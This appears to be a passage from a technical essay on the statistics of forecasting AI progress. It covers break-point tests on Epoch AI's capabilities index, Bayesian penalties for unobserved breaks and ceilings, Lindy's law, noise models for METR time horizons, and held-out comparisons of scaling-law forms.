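The broken form can describe both past and future bends in a trend, but an analyst can only test for bends that have already happened. A past bend has data points on both sides, so the analyst can compare a bent line with a straight one. Before a trend bends, its data look the same as those of a trend that never will.

### The Epoch index and April 2024

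The Epoch Capabilities Index turns scores on dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of the difference between the two. This puts models that were never tested on the same benchmark on a common scale.

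Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The data cover 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, and 17 of them set a new record. Epoch AI fitted those 17 with a single straight line and with two lines that meet at a break. It tried 5,000 dates for the break and kept 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared error. The fitted slope is 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a speed-up of 85%, slightly less than the reported figure of about 90%.

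| Fit | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slope | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two slopes | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

Lower AIC and BIC values are better. Removing AIC's penalty for the extra parameters shows that the best two-slope curve makes the data about 100 times as probable as the best single line does. BIC divides this ratio by √17 for each of the two extra parameters, or by 17 in total, which leaves the Bayes factor of 5.7 that Epoch AI reports. With even prior odds, the two-slope form has a posterior probability of 85%.

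The earlier slope rests on little data. Only five of the 17 record-setting models came out before 2024, and their scores are very uncertain. GPT-4's score of 125.8, for example, has a confidence interval from 114.6 to 132.7. The fit gives all 17 points equal weight.

### Paying for the search

Some date will always look like the best place for a break, even if the trend is straight. Particle physicists have the same problem when they search for a particle of unknown mass, and call it the look-elsewhere effect. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) gives the Higgs boson as an example. The ATLAS experiment found an excess of 5.9 standard errors at one mass, but correcting for the whole range of masses searched reduced its significance to 5.1. This correction raised the calculated probability of such an excess arising by chance about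 100 times.

A Bayesian pays for the search by spreading the prior over all the places where the break could be. If the break date has a flat prior from L to U and the data determine it with a standard error σ, the Ockham factor for the date divides the evidence by

$$N = \frac{U - L}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}.$$

This is the ratio of widths from the one-parameter case. In *The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective*, Bayer and Seljak (2020) use the same ratio to correct an ordinary significance test.

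The penalty for searching over break dates depends on how many dates the data can distinguish, not on how many were tried. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, about 17 months, which corresponds to a standard error of about 5 months. The search covered roughly three and a half years, so the 5,000 candidates amount to only about three distinguishable dates (N ≈ 3). BIC's penalty of √17, or about 4, for the date is therefore slightly too harsh. An analyst who fixed the break at April 2024 after seeing the chart, and then penalised only the change in slope, would get a Bayes factor of about 24.

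The change in slope needs its own prior. If the analyst expects changes of around 8 points a year, as large as the earlier slope, a rough calculation from the published intervals gives a Bayes factor of about 6, so the BIC result is reasonable here. The Bayes factor would fall to 1 only if the analyst expected changes of 60 or 70 points a year, which is implausibly large for this index.

Ho and colleagues tested how often a fit that is free to place a break anywhere finds an acceleration that isn't there. They generated artificial data with no acceleration, fitted a line with one break, and counted an acceleration whenever the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one passed a threshold. The false alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. At the average rate, a positive result could multiply the odds of a real acceleration by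 only 1/0.38, or 2.6, even if the test never missed one. On the real data they also found a break in April 2024, with a ratio of 1.95, just under their threshold of 2. They recommend the test for flagging possible accelerations to investigate further.

Searching several metrics for a break, or repeating the search after every new model, raises the chance of a false alarm. In its later comparison of eight curves, Epoch AI reported all four metrics it tried. The capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks all showed an acceleration. A single straight line best fitted the fourth metric, which is based on a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools. That metric had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the comparison could easily have missed a break in it. The agreement between the other three is weaker evidence than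 it seems, because they score many of the same models and concentrate on programming and mathematics.

A Bayes factor against a constant slope also does not establish that the break was sudden. The original analysis did not compare the two-slope fit with a smooth acceleration. In the later analysis, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best across the three accelerating metrics, but several smoothly accelerating curves did well too. The data support a speed-up much more clearly than any particular shape for it. The shape matters for forecasts because the two-slope form holds the new pace at 15.5 points a year, while under a smooth acceleration the pace keeps rising.

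### A break the data have not reached

Suppose a loss has followed a power law over three decades of compute, where a decade is a factor of ten. An analyst compares the plain power law with a form that has one sharp break, which is equally likely to fall anywhere in a six-decade range. The data cover the first three decades of that range. Both forms have the same priors on the parameters they share.

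If the break lies beyond the data, both forms predict exactly the same observed losses, whatever the slope does afterwards. Half of the broken form's prior therefore earns the same evidence as the plain power law:

$$Z_{\text{broken}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,Z_{\text{plain}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,Z_{\text{inside}},$$

where Z_inside is the average evidence for breaks within the observed range. Perfectly clean data could push Z_inside to practically zero, but the Bayes factor against the broken form would still be only 2. If the analyst assumes from the start that the break lies ahead, the Bayes factor is 1 and no data from the first three decades can change it.

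Data that rule out every break within the observed range favour the plain power law, but they also make a future break more likely. With even prior odds, the analyst starts with 50% on no break, 25% on a break within the observed range and 25% on a break beyond it. Ruling out the breaks within the range raises the probability of no break to 67% and the probability of a break beyond the range to 33%.

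A wider prior usually lowers a form's evidence, but extending the prior on the break's location further beyond the data reduces the evidence the broken form loses. The table assumes even prior odds and data that rule out any break in the first three decades.

| Break equally likely over | Bayes factor against the broken form | Probability of a break in the next three decades |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decades | 2 | 33% |
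| 12 decades | 1.33 | 14% |
| 30 decades | 1.11 | 5% |

The Bayes factors are all too small to matter, but the forecasts differ by a factor of six. A prior that excludes future breaks, like the one Lee and colleagues built for error curves, would reduce the forecast probability of a break to 0% without lowering the marginal likelihood.

Cosmologists have known for years that a parameter the data can't constrain incurs no Ockham penalty. *Bayes in the sky* (2008), a review of Bayesian methods in cosmology, explains that model comparison doesn't penalise such parameters while "awaiting better data". *Bayesian evidence for the tensor-to-scalar ratio $r$ and neutrino masses $m_\nu$* (2021) calls this "a widely unappreciated fact". According to *Limitations of Bayesian Evidence Applied to Cosmology* (2008), the penalty applies only when the prior range is well argued and the likelihood is narrow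 compared with it. The likelihood is flat for a break beyond the data, so the second condition fails.

In cosmology this is often harmless, because the aim is to explain existing observations. It matters to a forecaster, because the following three cases have identical evidence but lead to different losses beyond the data. If the exponent is 0.1 and there is no floor, three more decades of compute cut the loss to 50% of its present value. If a break one decade ahead halves the exponent, the loss falls only to 63%. If the curve goes flat at that point, the loss stops at 79%.

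A gentle break can be detectable before the data reach it. Suppose the exponent in the broken form drops by 0.1 at a break one decade beyond the last data point. With a sharpness parameter s of 1, the curve at the last point is already about 1% above the old power law, a difference that might be detectable with accurate training runs. With s = 0.2, the difference is about 0.00002%.

Caballero and colleagues found a sharp break when they trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers. The error began to fall much faster at a training set of about 415 examples, and they needed runs with at least 720 examples to extrapolate the curve accurately. Even when they simulated the curve without noise, as if they had averaged over infinitely many runs, they needed data up to 415, so better measurements of smaller runs could not have replaced a run near the break.

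Past data can inform predictions about future breaks only if the prior links the two. Suppose breaks occur at a constant but unknown rate, and the analyst gives that rate an exponential prior with a mean of one break per three decades. The probability of at least one break in the next three decades is then 50% before the data and 33% after three decades without a break. The absence of breaks lowers the probability of a future break under this prior, whereas it raised that probability from 25% to 33% when there could be only one break. The likelihood of the observed losses provides no evidence about which prior is right.

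### A ceiling far above the data

A distant ceiling is just as hard to test. If the time horizon follows a logistic curve with a ceiling K, it falls below the exponential that matches its early growth by a fraction H/K, where H is the current horizon. At a horizon of 10 hours, a ceiling of 1,000 hours lowers the curve by 1% and a ceiling of 100 hours lowers it by 10%, while the error bars on a single model are about a factor of two in each direction.

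A log-uniform prior on the ceiling from 0.1 hours to 10 million hours spans eight factors of ten, so it puts five eighths of its probability on ceilings above 100 hours. If all the ceilings above 100 hours fit the data about as well as the exponential, the Bayes factor against a ceiling can't exceed 8/5, or 1.6, even if the data rule out every lower ceiling. More generally, the limit is 1 divided by the prior probability of the parameter values that the data can't distinguish from the simpler form.

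At three doublings a year, the exponential forecast for the horizon reaches about 5,100 hours in three years. The forecast is about 840 hours with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, and 98 hours with a ceiling of 100 hours. If an analyst fits a logistic curve and the posterior for the ceiling spans several factors of ten, that posterior mostly reflects the prior.

### Lindy's law

If the data don't determine when a trend will end, the forecaster has to get a prior from somewhere else. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander proposes Lindy's law as the default for trends that nobody understands. Under this law, a process will typically continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In his example, someone who reads that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago might expect an eruption in the next hour, but shouldn't if it last erupted 100,000 years ago.

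The rule follows from assuming that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. If it has lasted T years, it will end within another t years only if more than a fraction T/(T + t) of its life has already passed. When every fraction is equally likely, the probability is

$$P(\text{ends within } t) = 1 - \frac{T}{T+t} = \frac{t}{T+t}.$$

Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, so its age in years, T, is 7. The chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%, and its median remaining life is seven years. He describes seven years as the average, but the mean of this Pareto distribution is infinite.

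The formula also follows from assuming a constant but unknown chance of ending per year, with a flat prior on that rate. The choice of coordinates matters here too. A log-uniform prior on the rate needs a lower limit, and as that limit approaches zero, so does the predicted chance of the trend ending within any fixed period. Lindy's law therefore depends on the choice of prior.

The 22% also depends on when the clock started and what it measures:

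| Clock | Chance of a change within two years |
|---|---|
| Trend began in 2019, seven years ago | 22% |
| Trend began in 2017, nine years ago | 18% |
| Trend last changed in 2024, two years ago | 50% |
| Compute since 2019, if it now grows half as fast | 12.5% |

The third row poses the biggest problem for Alexander's figure. He applies the rule to the time since a trend last changed shape, and Epoch AI's analysis puts a change in April 2024. An analyst who accepts that break should restart the clock there, which raises the chance of another change within two years to about one half. The rule doesn't specify the direction of the change, so it need not be a slowdown. In the last row, the clock counts tenfold increases in compute instead of years. Two years at half the old pace then add only as much as one year at the old pace, so the chance is 1/8.

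The shape of the distribution matters less over two years than over longer periods. With the same seven-year median, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 22% under Lindy's law and 18% under an exponential distribution. The chance that it lasts another 30 years is 19% under Lindy's law and 5% under the exponential.

The best argument for Lindy's law is that forecasters often place the end of a trend suspiciously close to the present. Besides solar power, Alexander cites the United Nations, whose projections for countries with falling birth rates repeatedly showed the decline easing while it continued at the same pace. Under Lindy's law, a forecaster needs a specific reason to predict an end that near. The law also puts substantial probability on both an early end and a very late one, which is sensible when the process is not understood.

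The argument's weakest point is its assumption that we observe the trend at a random moment. People start charting a trend because it has become impressive or expensive, which might happen more often at some stages than at others. Forecasters also know something about AI progress, such as roughly what it costs to build a data centre.

### Limits on compute, data and money

Alexander regards Lindy's law as a fallback and thinks it is best to understand the process behind the trend. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. An engineer could have calculated the limit of the last type of engine, and an economist could have predicted that nobody would pay to develop a better one, but they could not have worked out either from the age of the trend.

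Growth in spending on AI must also stop eventually. If the largest training run cost 5 billion dollars and the cost tripled every year (invented numbers), it would reach 405 billion after four years and exceed the world's entire annual output within ten. In practice, growth would stop much earlier, when investors no longer expected a return. An analyst can therefore investigate budgets and revenue to set a prior on the date of a slowdown.

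A change in how developers divide their compute can also end a period of fast growth. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success) accounts for a sizable share of compute spending. For example, if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of all compute and grows tenfold a year while total compute triples each year, its share reaches 37% after three years and would have to pass 100% in the fourth. From then on, it can grow only as fast as total compute.

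A causal model can also predict how large the break will be, which Lindy's law can't. Ho and colleagues estimate that the capabilities of leading models rise by 0.55 units a year on their scale. If training compute stopped growing, they estimate that better algorithms would still add about 0.3 units a year, a bit over half the current pace. The 0.3 figure is rough, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5, and it assumes that researchers could keep improving algorithms at the same rate without more compute for experiments. They also note that AI systems could speed up AI research, which would bend the trend upward.

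Causal models are risky because they include only the limits, and the ways around them, that the forecaster has thought of. Researchers have repeatedly found new sources of training data when the old ones seemed about to run out, and nobody knows how long that will continue. The plateau forecast by Ge and colleagues depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives, and a forecaster cannot determine that from a budget or a construction schedule.

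For the next few years, the causal approach is probably better for forecasting compute and funding, because companies plan data centres and raise money well in advance. Lindy's law is more useful for breakthroughs, unknown obstacles and the distant future. An analyst can combine them by concentrating the prior for a slowdown on the years when known limits would start to slow the trend, and spreading some extra probability over other dates. That extra probability should be smaller than the Lindy figure, which already covers every way a trend can end, including running out of money.

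## Choosing the measurement scale and the noise model

A noise model describes how far measurements tend to fall from the true curve, so it determines the likelihood. Two analysts who compare the same forms under the same priors can get opposite results because one measures errors in minutes and the other in log-minutes.

### Minutes or logarithms

Minimising squared error is equivalent to maximising a likelihood with normal errors of constant variance. A fit in minutes therefore assumes the same typical error, in minutes, for a 2-minute horizon as for a 160-minute one, so the early models, with their short horizons, have almost no influence on it. In a fit to the logarithms of the horizons, a miss by a factor of two counts the same at every horizon.

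METR's confidence intervals fit an error of constant size in the logarithm of the time horizon much better than one of constant size in minutes. In its January 2026 release, the interval is 5 minutes wide for GPT-4 and 559 minutes wide for Claude Opus 4.5, but the upper end of each is about 4.3 times the lower end. A constant error in minutes large enough for Opus 4.5 would extend GPT-4's interval down to minus four and a half hours.

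The one decent reason to fit in minutes is that a forecaster may care mostly about recent models. But the analyst can emphasise those models by starting the series later, or by openly giving old models less weight, without adopting an implausible noise model.

The choice of scale matters less for training loss, because losses cover a narrow range. With squared errors on the raw scale, a 1% relative miss at a loss of 4 counts four times as much as one at a loss of 2. For an error rate that falls from 50% to 0.5%, a 1% relative miss at the start counts 10,000 times as much as one at the end.

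The following invented data show how the choice of measurement scale can change which curve the comparison favours. The exponential triples every year, and the S-curve is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 160 minutes.

| Year | Measured (min) | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 5 | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 20 | 22.5 | 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 67.5 | 100 |
| 4 | 150 | 202.5 | 150 |
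| Squared error in minutes | | 3,825 | 35 |
| Squared error in natural logarithms | | 0.46 | 4.68 |

If the analyst estimates the size of the errors from each fit, assuming normal errors in minutes makes the data about 120,000 times as likely under the S-curve as under the exponential. Assuming normal errors in logarithms instead makes the data about 340 times as likely under the exponential. The S-curve fits the last two points exactly but puts the first one too low by a factor of eight, which is a small error in minutes but a large one in logarithms.

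### Comparing likelihoods across scales

An analyst might want to treat the scale as one more thing to compare, and ask whether an exponential with logarithmic errors beats an S-curve with errors in minutes. The two likelihoods are not directly comparable, because one is a probability per minute and the other a probability per unit of log-minutes. The change-of-variables rule for priors applies to data as well:

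$$p(y) = p(\log y)\,\frac{1}{y}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log L_{y} = \log L_{\log y} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log y_i.$$

For the five invented points, the sum is 15.3. The table applies the correction to the best log-likelihoods.

| Curve | Errors normal in | Log-likelihood as computed | Converted to minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | minutes | −12.0 | −12.0 |
| Exponential | logarithms | −1.1 | −16.4 |
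| S-curve | logarithms | −6.9 | −22.2 |
| Exponential | minutes | −23.7 | −23.7 |

Without the correction, the exponential with logarithmic errors seems to beat the S-curve with errors in minutes by a factor of about 50,000. With the correction, the S-curve wins by a factor of 87. The uncorrected comparison is meaningless because its result depends on the units. Writing the horizons in hours instead of minutes adds 20.5 to the log-likelihoods in the two "minutes" rows and nothing to the other two, which reverses the uncorrected result.

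The correction depends only on the data, so it cancels when both forms use the same scale. Comparing AIC or BIC values across scales requires adding twice the sum of log y to the value computed on the log scale.

The corrected result still isn't a good reason to believe the S-curve. The S-curve is favoured only if the typical error is 2.6 minutes at every horizon, which is less than 2% of a 150-minute horizon. If the analyst already knows that measurements can be off by a factor of two, the error size shouldn't be estimated from the fit alone. Fixing it so that 95% of measurements fall within a factor of two of the curve makes the exponential about 20 million times as likely as the S-curve. The error size therefore needs a prior too, and for time horizons there is information to base it on.

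### A sigmoid fitted in minutes

Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid with its inflection point in June 2025 by minimising the mean squared error on the raw horizons, in minutes. They used the 15 models that METR labelled as leading when released, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

With normal errors and 15 points, that gap would correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 160 million, too large for any sensible prior to reverse. But METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. An exponential fitted in minutes would score better than 340 on this measure, because the fit would minimise that error directly. The paper doesn't report such a fit, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the shape of the curve.

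A single miss could also produce the figure of 340. Multiplied by 15 models, 340 gives a total squared error of about 5,100, which one error of 71 minutes would account for. For a model with a horizon of 135 minutes, an overestimate of 71 minutes is a factor of 1.5, well within METR's usual error bars. The sigmoid's score of 27 corresponds to a typical error of about 5 minutes, which is longer than GPT-4's entire horizon on the newer task suite, so the score is nearly uninformative about how well the curve describes the early models.

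Their other results also depend heavily on what each curve was meant to fit:

| Curve | Fitted to | Mean squared error in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Horizons in minutes | 27 |
| Two-part product of sigmoids | Successes and failures on tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 |
| Two-part product of splines | Successes and failures on tasks | 512 |
| Two-part product of exponentials | Successes and failures on tasks | 2,875 |

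Only the single sigmoid was fitted to the quantity in the last column. The two-part product of exponentials approaches METR's exponential as its reasoning term shrinks to zero, so in principle it could score almost as well, but its error is more than eight times as large. A lack of flexibility can't explain that, so the difference must come from the fitting target and the priors.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison of errors "not fair" because the curves were fitted by minimising different things, and they note that their models have more parameters and that all the scores are in-sample. They also say that continued exponential growth is plausible, and in their conclusion they describe progress as "plateauing or possibly linear". A logistic curve is almost straight near its inflection point when the horizon is plotted in minutes, so it will closely fit recent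 horizons that rise along a straight line, wherever its ceiling is.

### The ceiling and the models that followed

The paper doesn't report the fitted ceiling. The inflection date implied a ceiling of roughly four to seven hours, and the size of the errors gives a separate upper limit. With a mean squared error of 27 over 15 models, the curve can't miss any model by more than about 20 minutes. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 135 minutes on the older task suite, so the curve was at most at 155 minutes when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The curve had already passed half its ceiling by then, so the ceiling is below 310 minutes, or about 5.2 hours. GPT-5's horizon is about 1.6 times as long on the newer suite, which would put the limit there at roughly 8 hours.

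Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours is above that limit, but its confidence interval is so wide that this is weak evidence by itself. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours, about twice the limit, is much stronger evidence, and the single sigmoid had very probably failed by then. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* makes the same case with a chart that compares the next model released with the fitted curve.

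The paper's data also end just before Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month as the last model included. METR's January 2026 release, published a few days before the paper, put Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes. Leaving out one recent model affects a fit to minutes more than a fit to their logarithms.

The two-part product is more consistent with these measurements. It places the base component's inflection in November 2024 and the reasoning component's on 6 June 2026, and its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. Horizons from the first half of 2026 can therefore do little to distinguish those two forecasts. The newer measurements also don't support the original exponential, which doubled every seven months, because growth since 2024 has been much faster.

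The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, is a position paper titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. That title is considerably bolder than the first version, which presented its answer to the question of whether capabilities were increasing exponentially as "a competing hypothesis". The abstract still claims that the inflection point has already passed, and now also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. That call is sensible, but an evaluation on models released since the original analysis would count against the claim about the inflection point.

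Future measurements may not do much more to settle the matter. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member guesses that horizons on METR's kind of software task will exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026, and expects that METR might struggle to build new tasks that could measure horizons that long.

### Noise inside each horizon

A trend fit treats each horizon as a data point, but the horizon depends on a noise model for successes and failures on tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines how much the modelling choices used to estimate horizons matter. It focuses on Opus 4.6, the model closest to the upper end of the task suite.

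METR's usual logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Models sometimes fail those tasks, and a failure to which the curve gives almost no probability greatly lowers the likelihood. The fit compensates by making the curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR demonstrated this by editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although the edited results were strictly better, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

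METR then tried about a dozen alternatives, including a curve that allows a 0.5% chance of failure on any task, curves with thicker tails, and smooth curves with no fixed formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. These changes mostly fall within the published confidence intervals.

To compare the alternatives, METR hid one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted each model's results on it. The best predictions came from a logistic curve with a single slope for all models:

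$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta\log_2 t,$$

where α_j measures the ability of model j. Estimating a separate slope for every model seems to add more noise than information. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the two trends have the same shape and can't provide independent evidence about the form.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, confirmed the advantage of a shared slope with a broader set of tests, in which it beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. They also tested whether repeated runs on a task are independent. If they were, about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task would be all successes or all failures, but the observed figure is 83%.

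Repeated runs therefore contain less information than their number suggests. One of METR's alternatives uses a correlation of 0.1 between runs, which means six runs contain only as much information as four independent ones. An analyst who models the runs directly and ignores the correlation will overstate how decisive the evidence is.

Task lengths are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human completion times fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of 4. The longest recorded lengths are probably overestimates on average, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. This inflates the estimated horizons of the strongest models.

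To estimate the size of this effect, METR added noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated to zero noise. The usual logistic estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The shared-slope estimate fell by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes, so the correction brought the two estimates much closer together. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out that the true reduction for the leading models is zero or as much as 60%.

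Such corrections matter for comparing forms because they affect the newest models most. Lowering every horizon by 35% would only shift the trend, but lowering just the last of three points a year apart by 35%, or 0.62 doublings, reduces the quadratic coefficient q by 0.31. In the earlier invented example, where q was 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2, this would leave q about one standard error from zero. With a prior ten standard errors wide, the Bayes factor would change from 2.2 in favour of curvature to more than 6 against it.

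For a trend in time horizons, a reasonable noise model gives each model its own error in logarithms:

$$u_i \sim N\big(f(t_i),\; s_i^2 + \omega^2\big).$$

Here u_i is the base-2 logarithm of the measured horizon, s_i comes from its confidence interval, and ω allows for real differences between models released at the same time. If the intervals cover 95%, s is about 0.5 doublings for GPT-4 and 0.95 for Opus 4.6. Without ω, Opus 4.6 gets about a third of GPT-4's weight. With squared error in minutes, the same proportional error would count about 42,000 times as much for Opus 4.6 as for GPT-4.

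Assuming independent errors is still too simple, because all the models attempt the same tasks. A mistake in the length of a long task affects every strong model at once and can bend the end of the trend. Modelling the task results and the trend together is cleaner. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* does this and finds that four different trends fit about equally well.

### Index points and minutes

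The Epoch Capabilities Index rises along one or two straight lines, while time horizons curve steeply upwards, but much of this difference comes from the vertical axis. When Epoch AI compares curves, it uses the index as it is and takes the logarithm of the time horizon to make progress roughly linear. A curve that is exponential on the log scale would be doubly exponential in minutes.

Both measures use an S-shaped function of ability minus difficulty. METR measures difficulty as the logarithm of human time, so the ability it estimates is the logarithm of the horizon. Converting that estimate back to minutes turns steady gains in ability into exponential growth, whereas the index stays on the ability scale.

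The index and the time horizon agree closely under a rough conversion. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose from 125.8 to 150 and the time horizon rose from 3.5 to 214 minutes, which is 5.9 doublings. One doubling is therefore worth about 4 index points. The index has risen 15.5 points a year since April 2024, which converts to a doubling time of about 96 days, close to METR's 89 days since 2024. Linear growth in the index and exponential growth in the horizon are therefore almost the same finding, at least over this range. The conversion relies on only two models, and GPT-4's index score is very uncertain.

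"Exponential" therefore describes the horizon in minutes. Whether capability also grows exponentially depends on how much capability each extra minute of horizon represents. Someone estimating how much paid work can be delegated has a reason to use minutes, since employers pay for time. But there is no general reason to think that going from 100 to 101 hours is as large an improvement as going from 1 hour to 2.

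Doublings of human time also add different amounts of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line between log human time and difficulty with a flexible rising curve, and their models predicted held-out tasks better on all 12 measures. The curve is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI systems, so progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

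If ability rose steadily, horizons calculated with this curve would rise quickly through the flat region and then slow down. An analyst could mistake that for a burst of progress. The leading models crossed the region between early 2023 and early 2025, a period that includes the April 2024 break in Epoch AI's index. METR's published horizons are less exposed to the problem because they are almost identical to the abilities that Nguyen and Fithian estimate, once rescaled. They say this may be because METR's straight-line assumption in effect makes its method measure general ability on the tasks, with the results labelled in minutes.

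The index's scale is a convention, and the size of a point depends on the assumed S-shape. An increasing transformation of the index would keep the models in the same order but could turn a straight trend into a curved one.

A sharp break is sturdier than a smooth curve in this respect. If v = φ(u) is a smooth rescaling of u, then

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \varphi'(u)\,\frac{du}{dt}.$$

At the break, φ′(u) is the same on both sides, so the ratio of the two slopes is the same on every smooth scale. An 87% speed-up at a single moment in index points is therefore also 87% at that moment in minutes. Smooth acceleration, however, depends on the scale, since an exponential accelerates in minutes but not in logarithms. The rule also doesn't hold for a scale that has a sharp bend of its own, such as one made by joining easy tasks to much harder ones.

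Forecasts of concrete events don't depend on the unit if the analyst converts both the curve and its errors. By the rough conversion above, going from a 4-hour to a 40-hour horizon takes 3.3 doublings, or about 14 index points. At the pace since April 2024, that would take about ten and a half months in either unit.

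## Testing the forms on held-out training curves

Finished training curves allow a direct test of extrapolation. Lee and colleagues collected 324 of them, fitted each form to the small-scale part of each curve, and scored its predictions on the held-out part.

| Data | Curves | What grows | What each curve measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 72 | Training examples | Error rate of image classifiers |
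| Language | 20 | Training examples | Loss or task score |
| nanoGPT | 24 | Width of the model | Loss |
| ColPret | 192 | Tokens seen in training | Loss of large language models |
| Double descent | 16 | Width or training examples | Test error or loss |

ColPret is a public collection of training records. Lee and colleagues dropped one of its curves because it was too noisy and another because its loss levelled off. The second reason is odd, since the test includes saturating forms.

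Their main score is the root mean squared log error,

$$\text{RMSLE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\log \hat y_i - \log y_i\big)^2},$$

where the sum runs over the n hidden points, ŷ is the prediction and y is the true value. A score of 0.10 means a typical miss of about 10%, whether the error rate is high or low.

### Different winners on different data

The first five rows of the table use the single best-fitting curve of each form. The last row is for the neural network that Lee and colleagues trained on artificial curves.

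| Form | Images | Language and nanoGPT | ColPret | Double descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.105 | 0.059 | 0.073 | 0.114 |
| Power law with a floor | 0.082 | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.114 |
| Shifted form | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.133 |
| Plateau form | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.091 |
| Broken form | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.100 | 0.047 |
| Learned prior | 0.028 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.033 |

On images, the plateau and broken forms have nearly the same error, less than half that of the plain power law. On ColPret, the plateau form is the best of the five and the broken form is the worst, behind even the plain power law. The best form also varies within the language data. The broken form does best on machine translation, the plateau form on language modelling, and the shifted form on BIG-Bench, a collection of varied tasks.

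Caballero and colleagues had used the same image and language curves when they proposed the broken form. They found it the most accurate on 69% of the image curves and 75% of the language curves, while no other form was the most accurate on more than 14% of either. But these percentages don't show how large the errors are, and a large error should worry a forecaster with only one curve. In their results, five of the 72 image curves account for about 40% of the broken form's total error, and the plain power law is more accurate on all five.

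Their table also shows how little we can learn about a floor from the early part of a curve. On 57 of the 72 image curves, the power law has the same held-out error with or without a floor, presumably because the best-fitting floor was zero.

The score also depends on who does the fitting. The broken form's error on the image curves averages 0.032 in Caballero and colleagues' own fits and 0.041 in Lee and colleagues' refits. The original code didn't specify how to choose the number of breaks, so Lee and colleagues tried four procedures. Across these, the error ranged from 0.041 to 0.058 on images and from 0.038 to 0.099 on double descent. Three of the four would have ranked the broken form below the plateau form on images.

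Some knowledge of scaling laws is still much better than none. Lee and colleagues also tried general-purpose regression methods, and one that used polynomials was typically off by a factor of about 50 on the image curves.

### The MCMC versions and their priors

A single best fit has no error bars, so Lee and colleagues also fitted the five forms by MCMC. They also scored the resulting forecasts by log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability density that a forecast gives to the hidden points. A higher score is better. The table shows the results for ColPret.

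| Form | Error, best fit | Error, MCMC | Log-likelihood, MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.073 | 0.077 | 1.33 |
| Power law with a floor | 0.055 | 0.053 | 1.84 |
| Shifted form | 0.084 | 0.050 | 1.80 |
| Plateau form | 0.041 | 0.042 | 1.79 |
| Broken form | 0.100 | 0.069 | 2.73 |

The plateau form has the smallest MCMC error (RMSLE), although that error varied a lot between repeated runs. The broken form has the highest log-likelihood, and gives each hidden point about 2.6 times the density that the plateau form does. The two scores can disagree because RMSLE measures only the error in the centre of a forecast, while log-likelihood also penalises error bars that are too narrow or too wide. An analyst would choose the plateau form here for a single-number forecast and the broken form for probabilities.

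Overconfidence can lower the density a form assigns to hidden points far more than it raises the form's error. On the double-descent curves, the plain power law's MCMC error is about 2.4 times the broken form's, but the density it assigns to a typical hidden point is about 130,000 times lower. The plain power law can't bend upwards, so its predictions can't reflect uncertainty about whether the curve will.

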